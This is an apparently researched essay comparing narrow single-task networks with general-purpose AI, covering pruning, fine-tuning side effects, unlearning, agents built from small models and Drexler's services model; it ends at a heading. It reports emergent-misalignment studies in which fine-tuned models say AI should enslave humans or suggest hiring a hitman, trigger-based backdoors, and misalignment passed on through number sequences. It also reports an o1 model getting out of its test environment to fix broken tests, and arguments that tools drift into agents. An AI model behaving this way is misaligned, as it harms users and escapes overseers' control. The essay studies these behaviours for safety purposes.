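Weather forecasting still relies on specialized systems. All the systems that Wessel and colleagues and Chalumeau and colleagues compared in October 2026 were built for the task, whether they used neural networks or equations. The networks train on decades of measurements from the whole globe and predict another set of measurements. Text about the weather is a poor substitute for these measurements, both as training data and as output.

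Chess programs probably have an even safer lead. Stockfish can score millions of positions a second, whereas a language model that writes out its reasoning gets through very few in the same time. When general-purpose models played each other in an exhibition on Google's Kaggle website in August 2025, some lost pieces to simple blunders. Newer models probably play better, but they would have to improve a great deal to match chess programs.

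Predicting a protein's shape is more like forecasting the weather than like programming. AlphaFold compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because parts that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. It outputs a position in space for each atom, and there may be thousands of atoms. A general-purpose model that needs a structure can run AlphaFold, which is usually more sensible than writing out the positions as text.

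These fields have large sets of numerical data, outputs that aren't naturally text, and tasks that stay the same for years. Programming and mathematics contests depend more on reading a new problem and reasoning about it, skills that a model can also learn from many other tasks. This pattern fits the examples, but it doesn't reliably predict which field general models will take over next.

### Can broader training make a network more predictable?

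Distribution shift matters less if a network's training already covered the unusual inputs. Broad training can therefore bring a network's error rate in use closer to its test error, a kind of predictability that people usually associate with narrow systems.

OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known early example. Radford and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. One network turned each image into a list of numbers, another did the same for the text, and training made the lists similar for matching pairs and different for mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, a program compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match.

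CLIP and a standard network trained specifically on ImageNet both classified 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's ordinary test photographs correctly, although CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet's own labelled examples. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP's accuracy fell to 60.2 per cent and the standard network's fell to 25.2 per cent. Using the ordinary test score to predict accuracy on sketches would have overestimated both networks, but CLIP by much less.

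The same paper contains a good reason not to replace the digit reader. CLIP correctly read only 88 per cent of the handwritten digits in a standard test, fewer than a very simple classifier trained on the pixels. Few images on the internet resemble those digits, so even broad training data can leave out the inputs that matter for a particular job.

CLIP may have done well on sketches because its training data contained many of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by removing drawings and other stylised images from the data. Models trained on the remaining photographs did much worse on drawings. This suggests that broad training helps mostly by making fewer inputs unfamiliar, and much less by helping a network handle those that remain unfamiliar.

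The cyclone experiment also supports this. Training on strong storms in one ocean helped FourCastNet forecast strong storms in another, but plentiful data on other weather didn't. The experiment also shows that training can be broadened without adding tasks. Every version of FourCastNet forecast the weather, and the useful variety came from including more oceans. The postal service could likewise add handwriting from 50 countries and still have a network that only reads digits. Adding tasks may sometimes help too. In an experiment with artificial parity puzzles, broader training let networks learn a skill that they struggled to learn when trained on it alone.

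Whether breadth is worthwhile depends on how many unfamiliar inputs it removes and what it costs on familiar ones. Take the network whose error rate rose from 1 per cent in testing to 5.95 per cent in use. Suppose broader training doubles its error rate on familiar inputs to 2 per cent but cuts the share of unfamiliar ones from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the network still gets all of those wrong. Its error rate in use is then

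0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 100% = 2.98%

The broader network has twice the error rate in the original test but makes half as many mistakes in use. If only 0.5 per cent of real inputs had been unfamiliar to the narrower network, its error rate would have been about 1.5 per cent. The broader network would have done worse, at 2 per cent, even if none of the inputs were unfamiliar to it. The postal service can find out which network makes fewer mistakes by running both on a random sample of last week's envelopes.

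## Making a narrow network out of a general one

General-purpose models have overtaken specially adapted systems in programming and mathematics contests, so a developer who needs one skill may have to use a model that has many others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) give reasons for wanting a narrow network instead. A smaller network costs less to run, and one with fewer skills may be easier to verify and less useful to someone building a weapon. They tried training networks on a narrow task from scratch and cutting down general networks that were already trained.

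### A skill that networks couldn't learn alone

Their main task uses strings of ones and zeros. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In a small version of the task, each string has two control bits followed by four task bits. The control bits determine which task bits count. If the task bits are 1001, the correct answers are:

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Their values | Answer |
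|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | first and third | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 01 | second and fourth | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | all four | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The network has to learn from examples which task bits go with which control bit. The last row is a composite task because it combines the two simple ones. A network that can already do the simple tasks only needs to compute the parity of their two answers. Here both answers are 1, so the parity is 0.

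The version in the experiment had four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit went with four task bits, so the composite task depended on 16 of the 64. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most within 200 million. They then trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone. None learned it within two billion examples, although their training included at least as many composite examples as the first group's.

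Parity is hard to learn because a partly correct method does no better than guessing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 bits is still wrong half the time, since the missing bit reverses the answer in half of all cases. The simple tasks let a network find the bits four at a time, and there are only 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

The researchers suggest that the first layer of neurons calculates the four simple parities and the second combines them. Networks with only one hidden layer did worse, as this explanation predicts. Of 40 such networks, 19 learned the composite task, and those took much longer. Widening the single layer until the network had as many parameters as the two-layer version didn't help.

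Broad training can therefore be necessary in practice for learning a narrow skill. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a large collection of text. Weather networks and Stockfish's network also learned their tasks without training on text.

The training in this experiment was also broad only in that it added four simpler parts of the same problem, and the finished network still computed only parity. A developer who knows the parts of a task can add them in the same way. This is harder for a task like writing software, which may depend on arithmetic, English and some understanding of what the customer wants. When nobody can list the parts, training on nearly everything may be the easiest way to include them.

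### Cutting away neurons

If a general network kept each skill in its own neurons, a developer could remove unwanted skills by deleting their neurons, which is called pruning. To decide which neurons to delete, Michaud and colleagues removed each one in turn and recorded how much the loss on the wanted task changed. They then deleted neurons in order, starting with those whose removal had changed the loss least.

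Researchers pruned networks that had learned two unrelated composite parity tasks, aiming to keep one and remove the other. In many networks, some neurons mattered to both tasks. Even after the researchers had pruned as much as they could without losing the task they wanted, a little more training could often restore part of the unwanted skill. In other networks, the unwanted skill was permanently lost. The outcome depended on the network's random starting point, so a developer couldn't have predicted it.

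A penalty during training worked better. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted task, minimising

L(θ) + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

where each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. If r is the overall size of a neuron's weights, this adds λr to the loss. Weight decay adds something closer to λr², whose slope, 2λr, fades as r shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights behind. The slope of λr stays at λ however small r becomes, which drives a useless neuron's weights all the way to zero.

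After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The result supports Drexler's claim that penalising resource use removes competence at other tasks, at least in a very small network.

They also tested pruning on a task close to the postal service's. They started with a network that had two layers of 1,200 neurons and read all ten digits with 98.7 per cent accuracy. From it they made small networks that had to read only even digits, with at least 97 per cent accuracy. For comparison, they used distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher. Those probabilities carry more information than a label. If the teacher gives an image a 90 per cent chance of being an 8 and a 9 per cent chance of being a 6, the student also learns that the two look alike.

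Pruning needed fewer examples than distillation to produce a network of a given size, and it also produced smaller networks. Neither distillation nor training from scratch could consistently reach 97 per cent accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

The results were similar for a language model. The researchers pruned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B to specialise in predicting Python programs, then trained what remained on more Python. This took less data than training a model of the same size from scratch or distilling one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

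However, deleting parts at random worked about as well. The randomly pruned model was worse at first, but further training on Python closed the gap. When a carefully pruned model had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one had reached 1.301. Either the model has no separate set of Python neurons, or this way of scoring neurons can't find them.

Michaud and colleagues tested the parity networks outside the target task, but not the pruned digit readers or language models. The pruned Llama is smaller and good at Python, but it may still be able to continue a French sentence. The pruning method works equally well when it deletes parts at random, so there is little reason to think it removed the unwanted skills specifically.

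It is unclear whether narrow versions of today's best models are possible. If a general model's ability is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to transfer a few of them to a small network. If its ability comes from one general method that it applies to everything, a narrow network might need the whole method to do its one job as well as the general model does.

### What else fine-tuning changes

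Developers who want a model for one job usually fine-tune it on examples of that job. The fine-tuned model keeps many of its other abilities, so it isn't a single-task network. All its tasks share the same weights, so fine-tuning for one can change its behaviour on others.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in February 2025 and describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. For example, one request was for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also let anyone on the computer alter the copy.

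The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The researchers chose a set of questions likely to reveal the problem, and 20 per cent of the model's answers to them were misaligned, meaning broadly that they were harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time, while weaker models showed almost no effect. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

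Betley and colleagues trained several other models to find out what caused the change. It didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but didn't volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the code, since giving flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it looks malicious.

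The effect was stronger when a question resembled the training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in some models that had seemed unaffected. A developer who tested only ordinary questions could miss the problem. Fine-tuning could also produce a model that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger.

Stopping the training early doesn't look like a solution. In an open Qwen model, the misaligned and normal versions began to diverge after about 40 training steps, while the model was still getting better at the coding task. The researchers also found the effect in a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or behave well, so fine-tuning can't merely have undone that training.

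### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad financial advice. Every example fits both the rule "give bad advice" and the rule "give bad advice about money, and good advice about everything else". The data contains no other subjects, so the task is underspecified, as it was for the postcode network that could read either the digit or the scanner mark.

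Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, judged by its efficiency and stability. They then looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, changing how the size of the training steps rose and fell. None of these ordinary changes to training produced a model that had learned the advice equally well and was clearly better behaved elsewhere, though narrower solutions may still exist.

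One explanation is that the model already has a representation of a malicious character from its original training, and fine-tuning only needs to strengthen it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while matching sets of correct answers didn't. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

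They then compared the model's internal numbers before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks those numbers down into about 2 million features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed those answers.

A reasoning model also became broadly misaligned when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers, without showing it any examples. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written answers. The researchers suggest rewards were enough because the model already represented the behaviour.

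Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested what happens when fine-tuning can't use such a representation. Blocking a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model's internal numbers during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. But blocking the small set also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. In this one model, the narrow behaviour seems to have depended on the same directions as the broad change.

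The spread to other subjects follows a fairly regular pattern, according to Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice in one subject, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in others. The two rates were related by

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 98 per cent becomes about 2.05. The constants α and β depended on the pair of subjects but were roughly the same for models of different sizes from different companies. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate for unsafe advice than for flattery.

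Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the same line. When a setting reduced unsafe advice on other subjects, it was mainly because the model had learned less of the trained behaviour. Changing which layers were trained changed the slope, β. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

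If α is −0.5 in both cases and 98 per cent of the medical answers are unsafe, training the early layers would make about 79 per cent of the home-repair answers unsafe, and training the late layers about 60 per cent. Restricting training to the late layers therefore limits the spread without preventing it, and for flattery it made almost no difference. It also leaves the model's other abilities in place.

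The prompt used in training also affects how widely the learned behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models fine-tuned under a prompt that gave them a character, such as "Competitor" or "Playful Mentor". When the researchers first trained the model to behave under that prompt much as it normally did, the effects of later training spread more widely in all nine tests. Behaviour learned in a character unlike the model's usual one stayed more closely tied to its prompt.

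Some researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as these studies suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. This doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 harmless examples fully reversed the damage from insecure code, but it is a reason to check whether such a repair lasts.

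The most systematic comparison is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples known to cause the effect, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. Their score for each was

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the rate of the behaviour. If deception rose from 20 to 40 per cent of answers, Δ would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

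The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging, but Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score may have a technical cause. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned the models by adjusting a small number of added weights, which left the main mixing mechanism untouched in 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers. The same training also reduced Ministral's general ability, which could explain part of its high score. They trained each combination of model and data only once, and they write that the reason for the effect "remains contested".

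They also found that a single score can miss the change. After training on insecure code, the eight models on average gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions Betley and colleagues had used, but they had become noticeably more discriminatory. Someone who fine-tunes a model for one job therefore has to test it on tasks far removed from that job, which the engineers of the digit reader never have to do.

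### Keeping knowledge out of a model

Developers can also try to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous or unwanted subject while leaving the rest of the model intact. Unlearning does this after training by adjusting the weights until the model does badly on the subject. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) review evidence that the knowledge can return after fine-tuning, sometimes even on harmless and unrelated data, and that rephrasing a question may be enough to reveal it.

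Filtering removes documents before training, so the model never learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied it to models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of which trained on 550 billion tokens. The effects of filtering withstand later fine-tuning better than those of unlearning, but filtering depends on recognising the right documents. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, although only 44 per cent of the documents it removes are hazardous. If it removed 8 million of 100 million documents, about 4.5 million of those removed would be harmless, and some 70,000 hazardous ones would remain.

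Gradient routing tolerates such mistakes better. It lets the model learn the unwanted subject but confines it to a part that developers can later delete. The version that Shilov and colleagues propose divides the weights into θ_forget, a small part reserved for the subject, and θ_retain, which is everything else. For text labelled as biology, say, training changes only the reserved part:

θ_forget ← θ_forget − η∇L, while θ_retain stays the same

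The program switches off the reserved part of the model for text labelled as something else, so the rest learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developers set the reserved part's parameters, θ_forget, to zero.

Training on unlabelled biology text mainly changes the reserved part of the network, which explains why the method still works when some documents are missed in labelling. In tests on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the unwanted subject, the method removed more of the network's Spanish than filtering did whenever some Spanish text was left unlabelled, but the network's English was somewhat worse.

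The researchers then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology. They tested how thoroughly each method had worked by fine-tuning the models on biology until they matched a model that had learned it normally.

| Method | What it removes | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU, a leading method | access to biology after training | 13 million |
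| Weak filtering | biology articles | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | also medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Shilov and colleagues' gradient routing | weights reserved for biology | 92 million |

The strictly filtered model had seen almost no biology, so 92 million tokens is roughly what it takes to teach the subject to a model of this kind from scratch. Gradient routing did equally well without discarding chemistry and medicine, though it needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same level on other subjects. Anyone with the weights and enough biology text can still restore the knowledge by training.

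An earlier test on a larger model had a more modest result. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how researchers confined 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to a small set of neurons in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, then removed those neurons. After retraining on virology, the model's loss was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on general educational text. This means that it gave the right token about 17 per cent less probability on average for biology and 3 per cent less for other text. The removal was selective, but the model had kept or regained much of its ability to predict biology text.

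All these models are tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues found that less of the unwanted subject leaked into the rest of the model as they increased its size from 8 to 64 million parameters. That range is too small to support confident predictions about models thousands of times larger.

Even if a subject were removed perfectly, the model would still be general-purpose, with a gap in its knowledge. To turn it into a single-task network this way, a developer would have to list every other subject and remove each one, including those that help with the wanted task. With distillation, the developer can instead choose what to put in, because a student that starts with random weights has to get its abilities from the examples the developer chooses.

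A student may still learn more than the intended skill from those examples. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on the numbers, without the instruction. The second copy gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, especially when their format resembled the training data. Some of the numbers, such as 666, had sinister associations, so a careful filter might have caught part of the problem. A student that could only output digits could not have given such answers.

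### Small language models in agents

AI agents often use one large model for every step of a job, even though many steps are simple. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Belcak and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA, argues that small models should handle most of this work. It outlines a procedure for moving an existing agent from large models to small ones. NVIDIA sells chips for running both, so it has no clear commercial reason to favour either, though it gains if agents become more common.

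The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends small models as the default for calling tools and filling in structured forms, with a large model in reserve for difficult reasoning, very long documents and decisions that affect safety. It adds that agents often spend more time waiting for other software than on anything that requires wide knowledge.

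The savings could be substantial. Suppose a call to the small model costs 1 and a call to the large one costs 20. If the agent always tries the small model first and passes a fifth of the calls on to the large one, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, a quarter of the cost of using only the large model. This works only if the program can identify which calls to pass on. Ordinary code can detect a badly formatted reply, but a well-formatted reply with the wrong customer number is harder to catch.

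Errors also add up over a long job, as they do over the five digits of a postcode. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right would complete about 82 per cent of 20-step jobs without a mistake, compared with about 90 per cent for a model that gets 99.5 per cent right. The survey relies on technical reports and public benchmarks, which mostly score models on separate tasks. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same complete jobs with each arrangement and count the failures, including those a person had to repair.

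A small language model is still a general network, because it has learned from broad text. Fine-tuning it to fill in forms can have the same side effects as fine-tuning a larger model. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B became misaligned about as much as Gemma-3-12B, with scores of 0.217 and 0.220.

Still, an agent's developer can give a small model one fixed job and measure its errors on real inputs, as the postal service does. If the job is to turn a customer's message into an order number and a refund amount, ordinary code can also reject any order number that doesn't exist and any refund larger than the original payment.

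## Many narrow systems or one general system

People who want broad ability could use thousands of single-task networks and send each job to the network that does it best. An AI agent that passes its routine steps to small models is a limited version of this idea. Drexler developed the full version, called Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that such a collection could eventually do everything people want from a general-purpose agent, while engineers could still test its parts one at a time.

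His critics doubt that separate services could keep up with one integrated system. Separate services also pose a problem for anyone who values predictability, because a system made of predictable parts may not be predictable itself.

### Comprehensive AI Services

In Drexler's model, a service is any task an AI system does for someone, such as translating a letter, driving a car or designing a spacecraft. No service needs every ability, and many can share components. A driverless car that talks to its passengers might combine separate systems for vision, planning, speech recognition and conversation.

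Shared components can also make a service more reliable. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on driving will have few examples of this in its training data. A component that has learned how children behave in playgrounds, where they often chase balls, could help the car.

The collection is general because one of its services is developing new services. When someone asks for something no existing service can do, the development service works out what they want, trains a system to do it, tests it and improves it after release. Drexler expects AI to automate more and more of this work, while people decide what they want built. He writes that "comprehensive" in his name for the model means effectively the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). But the ability belongs to the whole collection rather than to any single agent.

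The collection also needs a way to find the right service for each request. Drexler suggests describing each task and service by a list of numbers, and using training to place a task's list close to the lists of services that do it well. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for how much the task involves images and one for language. Reading a postcode might be (0.9, 0.2), the digit reader (0.9, 0.1) and a translation service (0.1, 0.9). The postcode task is 0.1 away from the digit reader and √(0.8² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.06 away from the translator, so it goes to the digit reader. Real lists would be much longer, but when Drexler was writing, software could already find 100 close matches among more than 10 million lists in milliseconds.

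If no service is close enough, the request goes to the development service, which collects data and trains a network for the new job. The collection is less adaptable than a general-purpose model here because the first person to ask has to wait for this process, while a general-purpose model can attempt the job at once, though perhaps badly.

Drexler thinks a collection of narrow systems has safety advantages that make up for this. Engineers can reuse a component that has passed its tests, and they can decide what information each component receives and keeps. They can also ask several independent systems for proposals and have others look for flaws. He notes an argument that highly capable general agents would be poor at checking each other, because they would have much of the same knowledge and would reason similarly.

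He acknowledges that the collection could be unsafe. Criminals could use its services, and someone could use the development service to build a dangerous agent. He also warns that connected services might together start to behave like an agent, even if nobody designed them to.

### After large language models

Drexler returned to his model in 2023, when it was clear that one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He accepted that language models considerably weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complicated to build, though he didn't think they refuted it. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

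He still thought the model described how people use AI. Developers adapt general models to particular roles with fine-tuning and prompts, and many products combine several models with ordinary software. In his view, general ability makes specialized systems cheaper to produce.

This seems right about how companies organise their products. But a translation service that consists of a prompted language model keeps the model's other abilities, so Drexler's reasons for expecting a narrowly trained network to lack them no longer apply. He found this worrying too, since a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate someone with harmful plans.

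Checks between services also become weaker if all the services run on the same model, because they are likely to share its mistakes. Developers can reduce this problem by training or prompting the models differently, and they can stop the models from communicating or remembering earlier exchanges. They would have to measure how well this works, because separately written programs have often failed on the same inputs.

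### The case for an integrated system

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that many complex tasks divide neatly into parts. His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. If one service understood the ideas and another wrote the essay, it is unclear what the first would pass to the second. A summary would leave out details that the second service turned out to need while writing.

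Ngo didn't object to a system having parts. A single network trained end to end may develop its own, and he expected these to work better than parts designed by people, because people don't understand how the best ones work. But the safety advantages Drexler claimed depend on each part having a known function. Ngo pointed out that calling each lobe of the human brain a service wouldn't make a person easier to predict.

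He also argued that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services needed similar abilities, it would be more efficient to build them once, in a system that could learn new tasks quickly. This has largely proved true for work with text, where a single large language model can translate, summarise and program. It has been less true in fields such as weather forecasting, where specialised networks still perform best.

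Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), a blog essay on Drexler's report, compares services with machines. A human body can run, lift and fight, but the car, the crane and the gun, which people built separately, each do one of those jobs better. Alexander asks whether separate systems would also work for tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People approach those tasks with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler answers that a system with such broad knowledge could still provide a service without being an agent. That may be true, but the system would no longer have narrow knowledge and would be much harder to test than the digit reader.

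Others, such as Gwern in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argue that competition will favour agents over "tool AIs", which only calculate and leave every action to people. Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent and more economically valuable because they can act for themselves and learn how to learn.

One advantage of a system that can act is that it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a sorting machine jams on parcels above some unknown weight between 0 and 1,000 grams. A system that can choose which weights to test can try 500 grams, then 250 or 750, halving the range each time. Ten tests locate the limit to within a gram, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A system that only receives records of parcels with random weights would need about 2,000 of them to do as well.

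A tool could get the same benefit by showing a clerk which weight to try next, but the clerk would slow it down, and the delay grows with the number of actions. If a job takes 1,000 actions and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take nearly three hours. A company whose rivals skip them will be tempted to do the same. Ngo expected this pressure to extend to chief executives. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one service's advice or on how another service carries it out, the company has little reason to keep them involved, and the services may end up as one system told to maximise the value of the company's shares. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

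*Tools want to become agents* describes another way that a tool could lead to an agent. If someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, the tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most useful one. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act. This argument applies to a planner that has information about itself and can propose almost anything. It doesn't apply to Stockfish, because Stockfish's plans can only contain chess moves.

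*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It adds that companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. The commercial point is hard to dispute, but the claim about training fits general-purpose models with tools better than it fits single-task networks such as those that play chess and Go.

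Drexler's collection also needs a coordinator. Matching one request to one service is fairly simple, but a months-long project needs a system that can plan, assign work and notice when the plan is failing. Ngo thought that such a coordinator would need broad knowledge of the world, and that if it had its own goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator from limited services too. In that case, he wrote, their real disagreement was about how well such a divided coordinator could compete.

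### Ten steps at 99 per cent

Suppose a job has ten steps, a different network does each one, and each network is right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and any error spoils the job, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90 per cent. With 100 steps it would be about 37 per cent.

Errors are often not independent, but however they overlap, a chain like this succeeds on between 90 and 99 per cent of jobs. If all ten networks fail on the same difficult jobs, only 1 per cent of jobs fail. If no two networks ever fail on the same job, their errors spoil 10 × 1 = 10 per cent of jobs. Assuming independence gives a success rate of about 90.4 per cent, which is close to the worst case.

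Shared errors do more harm when one system checks another. Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of the errors at each step and passes them to a person, who corrects them. The error rate per step falls from 1 to 0.2 per cent, and about 98 per cent of ten-step jobs succeed. If the checker was trained on the same data as the network it checks, it may catch only 20 per cent of errors. The error rate per step then falls only to 0.8 per cent, and about 92 per cent of jobs succeed, compared with about 90 per cent without a checker.

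Checking also creates work. If the better checker rejects 1 per cent of correct answers, about one job in six will need a person's attention. Running the same network again wouldn't resolve these jobs, because a frozen network repeats its mistakes.

All these figures assume that each network is still right 99 per cent of the time inside the chain. Engineers measured that rate on test inputs, but in the chain each network after the first receives whatever the previous one produces. Suppose 5 per cent of the correct outputs at each step have an unusual format or wording, and the next network handles only 60 per cent of those correctly. Its success rate becomes

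0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.05%

With nine handovers like this, the whole job has a 0.99 × 0.9705⁹, or about 76 per cent, chance of success, even though each network would still score 99 per cent on its own test. This is another case of distribution shift, but here the system itself causes it.

Engineers can find such problems by testing the whole chain on complete jobs. For example, they would test the digit reader together with the program that cuts postcodes into separate digits, because a badly cut seven may look like a one.

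A single general-purpose model that works in steps has the same difficulty. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, a paper on how companies use AI, cite a study of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Leading models of the time did 39 per cent worse on average when users gave incomplete instructions over several messages than when they gave full instructions at once. The models made assumptions too early and failed to recover from them. An integrated system has the advantage that it can look back at the original request, while a narrow network at step seven may receive only the output of step six.

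Connected systems can also affect each other in a loop. Suppose two shops sell the same rare book and each lets a program set its price once a day. One program sets the price at 0.998 times the other shop's, to be slightly cheaper. The other sets it at 1.27 times the first shop's, because its shop has better reviews. Each rule is completely predictable, but together they multiply the price by about 1.267 every day, so a 20-dollar book costs more than 24,000 dollars after 30 days.

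Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this, but each shop knew only its own. Testing either program against a fixed price from the other shop would have revealed no problem. Drexler's collection of services would have many more connections to check. A hundred services can form 4,950 pairs, and some problems may appear only when three or more services interact. He proposed studying which designs keep a collection stable and what kinds of agent-like behaviour could emerge from one. Services that run in a fixed order with few connections, as in a postal sorting program, are much easier to test than services that choose their own partners.

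### Proposals to avoid general agents

Some writers want society to choose narrower systems even if general ones would be more useful. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people. The current version, from March 2025, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Aguirre would still build powerful systems that have only one or two of these properties. A driverless car is autonomous and intelligent but not general. AlphaFold is intelligent but neither autonomous nor general. A chatbot such as GPT-4 is general and fairly intelligent, but it does little on its own. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, he argues that people can get the benefits of AI without the dangers if it remains a human tool.

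This proposal therefore allows very general models as well as single-task networks, as long as the general models have little autonomy. But a programmer can give such a model much more autonomy just by connecting it to new tools.

Aguirre wants governments to enforce the limits with caps on computing power, stricter liability and safety standards. A cap could prevent companies from training larger models, but it wouldn't stop anyone from giving an existing model more autonomy. Liability could discourage that if courts held companies responsible for what their agents did.

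Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" in 2025, meaning highly capable systems built for particular domains and kept under human control. But a domain can be much broader than a task. In medicine, a network that finds pneumonia in X-rays has one task, while a system that talks to patients, reads their notes and plans their treatment needs to understand language and know a good deal about how people live. Such a system might be a general-purpose model that its developers have restricted to medical work, and the restriction would be only as reliable as the prompt, training or interface that enforces it.

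Both proposals also face the commercial pressure that Gwern described. Ngo thought it unwise to rely on countries agreeing not to build unlimited agents, because people are generally bad at coordinating on that scale. Drexler was more hopeful that capable services would exist first and would help people detect and contain a dangerous agent, though people would have to build those defences beforehand.

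### How laws separate the two

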